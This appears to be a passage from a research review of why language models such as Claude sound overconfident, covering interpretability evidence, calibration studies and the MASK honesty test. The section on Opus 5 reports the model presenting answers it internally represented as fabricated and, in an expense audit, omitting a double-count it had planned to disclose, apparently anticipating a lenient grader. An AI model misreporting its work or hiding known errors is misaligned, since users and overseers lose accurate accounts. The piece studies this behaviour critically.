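The tracing method has important limits. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced it, derives the graphs from a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components, trained to imitate the originals, replace some parts of the network. A graph can therefore be wrong wherever the imitation is poor. The method also has trouble explaining why a feature is inactive, which is a serious drawback for studying why a model had no doubt.

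The interventions usually required much stronger changes to the features than any that occurred on the original prompts, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also studied just a few chosen examples on an old, small Claude model, so the results don't show what share of Claude's invented answers come from familiar names.

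Research on other models makes the general mechanism more believable. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity. Pushing the activations along these directions could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't. The tools used to find the directions were trained on a base model, but the directions also affected refusals in the chat version.

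This suggests that the base model already has a signal for recognising a name, and that post-training connects it to declining to answer. Earlier results showed that post-training damaged calibration in other models, but here it seems to have let the model act on a signal that the base model didn't use.

### When a model represents its answer as invented

In the familiar-name cases, the model invents an answer because it has suppressed its doubt. In Opus 5, by contrast, Anthropic found signs that the model sometimes internally represented a claim as fabricated while presenting it as true.

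The evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates the model's activations at each token into a short text description. A Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to look for cases where the model's internal state conflicted with its stated reasoning or contained something its visible behaviour didn't show. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. Awareness of fabrication was one of the main groups.

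In a separate example, Opus 5 noticed during an expense audit that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning it. When the model made this plan, the decoded descriptions included the idea that a grader might be lenient, although neither the prompt nor the model's visible text mentioned a grader.

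This suggests that a habit from training can affect what Claude discloses, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic selected transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model, so researchers can't use them to estimate how common the behaviour is in the released model. The descriptions are also generated text and could misdescribe the activations. To measure confidence with them, researchers would have to check how often the "fabrication" description also appears when the model gives a true answer.

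### Answers under conflicting documents

Confidence can also change because the instructions change. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this on eight model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended thinking. It used 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer.

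The questions came with three kinds of instruction. In the first, the conversation contained the model's answer, and the user then reported a source that contradicted it. The second was to answer only from the document. The third was to answer from the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. In all three, the model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then gave a final answer.

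A useful confidence rating should be lower when a model follows the false document than when it resists it, giving a negative correlation between confidence and following. Across all questions and instructions, this correlation ranged from −0.16 to −0.23 for the six other set-ups. For Claude, it was −0.02 without extended thinking and +0.01 with it, so Claude's confidence did not indicate whether it had followed the document.

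Jeripity Venkata also gives a correlation of −0.587 for Claude on obscure questions, with two of the three instructions combined (the reported source and own knowledge). According to the paper, the relationship reverses between these two instructions, so the patterns cancel. Claude is less confident when it follows the document after the user reports a source, but it often follows the document with high confidence when told to use its own knowledge.

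The made-up figures below show how a reversal like this could produce a correlation of zero, and how the document-only instruction could do so without a reversal.

| Explanation | Instruction | Answers following the document | Answers resisting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Reported source | 20, mean confidence 3 | 20, mean confidence 4 |
| Reversal | Own knowledge | 20, mean confidence 4 | 20, mean confidence 3 |
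| Reversal | Both combined | 40, mean confidence 3.5 | 40, mean confidence 3.5 |
| No reversal | Reported source and own knowledge | 40, mean confidence 3 | 40, mean confidence 4 |
| No reversal | Document only | 40, mean confidence 5 | None |
| No reversal | All three combined | 80, mean confidence 4 | 40, mean confidence 4 |

The correlation is zero whenever the two groups have the same mean confidence, as in both combined rows. On the obscure questions, the correlation for the reported-source and own-knowledge instructions together is −0.587. It would be near zero if their patterns had cancelled, so a full reversal can't be right there. A partial reversal is still possible, as is one on the famous questions, because the paper gives no separate correlation for either instruction.

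The document-only instruction is a better candidate explanation for at least part of the effect. Models given this instruction followed the document 97.8% of the time on average, and a confidence of 5 meant only that they were sure what the document said. Adding these answers mixes two kinds of confidence. GPT-4o's correlation weakened by a similar amount when the rest of the data was added.

| Model | Obscure questions, reported source and own knowledge | All questions and instructions |
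|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.59 | −0.02 |

The relationship was somewhat weaker in Claude to begin with, and Claude lost about as much of it as the other models did. Sonnet 4.6 still differs from the other models, but much less than it appears to from the pooled figures alone.

### "Performance of calibration without calibration"

Jeripity Venkata uses this phrase for Claude because its ratings varied more than any other model's and seemed to depend on the instruction rather than on what it knew. One pair of answers fits the description. Asked about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, Claude gave the same three facts about him under two instructions. Under one it accepted that he was a politician, and under the other it rejected this, with a confidence of 4 out of 5 both times. Those ratings can't both be well calibrated, because the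 answers contradict each other.

The claim that Claude's ratings lacked calibration is too strong for the results as a whole. The correlation between a model's confidence and whether it had known the fact beforehand was about 0.39 for Claude, compared with 0.10 to 0.28 for the five other set-ups with this figure. So Claude's ratings contained more information about its knowledge than theirs did. The study also didn't compute an expected calibration error or a Brier score, so it can't establish a lack of calibration.

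The study excluded answers that neither followed nor resisted the document, which also removed a lot of Claude's doubt. On obscure questions with a reported source, 46% of Claude's answers without extended thinking fell into this group, which included hedges and lists of several possible answers. In another 18%, Claude followed the document but rated its confidence at 1 or 2. GPT-4o's figures were 31% and 6%. Some of the excluded answers were just different mistakes, but many probably expressed the uncertainty the study was meant to measure.

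The subject's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, had a correlation of 0.38 with Claude's confidence, about the same as Claude's knowledge did. This fits the familiar-name circuit, but fame and knowledge are themselves correlated, so these results can't show which one Claude was using. Among the obscure questions, where fame varied little, the models' confidence was unrelated to fame and weakly correlated with knowledge (0.13, with all models combined).

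Jeripity Venkata suggests that RLHF may have trained Claude to express whatever level of confidence suits the instruction. The study doesn't test this, because it includes no base version of Claude and no versions from different stages of training. Extended thinking made little difference, and GPT-4o's results barely changed when it ran at Claude's temperature. Ruling out extended thinking and temperature doesn't show that RLHF is the cause, particularly when the reversal it is supposed to explain is in doubt.

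### Three reasons for missing doubt

A model can sound too sure because it has no internal signal of doubt, as with a firm misconception. Its written reasoning may then be as confident as its reply. Telling the model to be honest about its uncertainty doesn't help, because it has none to report. The Karpathy question shows how this can begin: a familiar name suppressed the features that would have led the model to decline.

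In other cases, the model has an internal signal of uncertainty but doesn't express it in its answer. On the cube puzzle, Opus 5 expressed doubt in its written reasoning but not in its answer. Claude Sonnet 4's improvement when told to hedge may be another example.

Instructions or training can also override an internal signal that would otherwise reach the answer. Anthropic ran a test called MASK on 904 prompts. The test elicits a model's stated belief, then checks whether pressure from a user or system prompt makes the model contradict it. Opus 5 contradicted its stated beliefs slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 but less often than the other models. MASK compares a model's statements with each other, so it can detect an override without access to the model's internals, but it can't detect a doubt the model never expresses.

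Researchers could tell the three failures apart by measuring discrimination at several points. The AUROC values here are invented to illustrate each failure.

| Failure | Internal confidence | Stated confidence, neutral prompt | Stated confidence, prompt that favours certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal signal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Signal doesn't reach the answer | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Instructions override the signal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

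Outside researchers can fill in the last two columns for Claude, but agreement among samples is a poor substitute for the first column. If Claude gave the same wrong answer every time while its activations indicated that the answer was fabricated, researchers who relied on sampling would conclude that it had no doubt.

It is harder to tell whether training overrode the signal, because the table would show the same pattern if the signal had never reached the answer. Anthropic could distinguish the two by comparing versions of Claude from different stages of post-training. If early versions of Opus 5 reported guessing on puzzles like the cube net and later versions didn't, training would be the likely cause. If no version reported it, post-training may have failed to teach the model to report its doubt.
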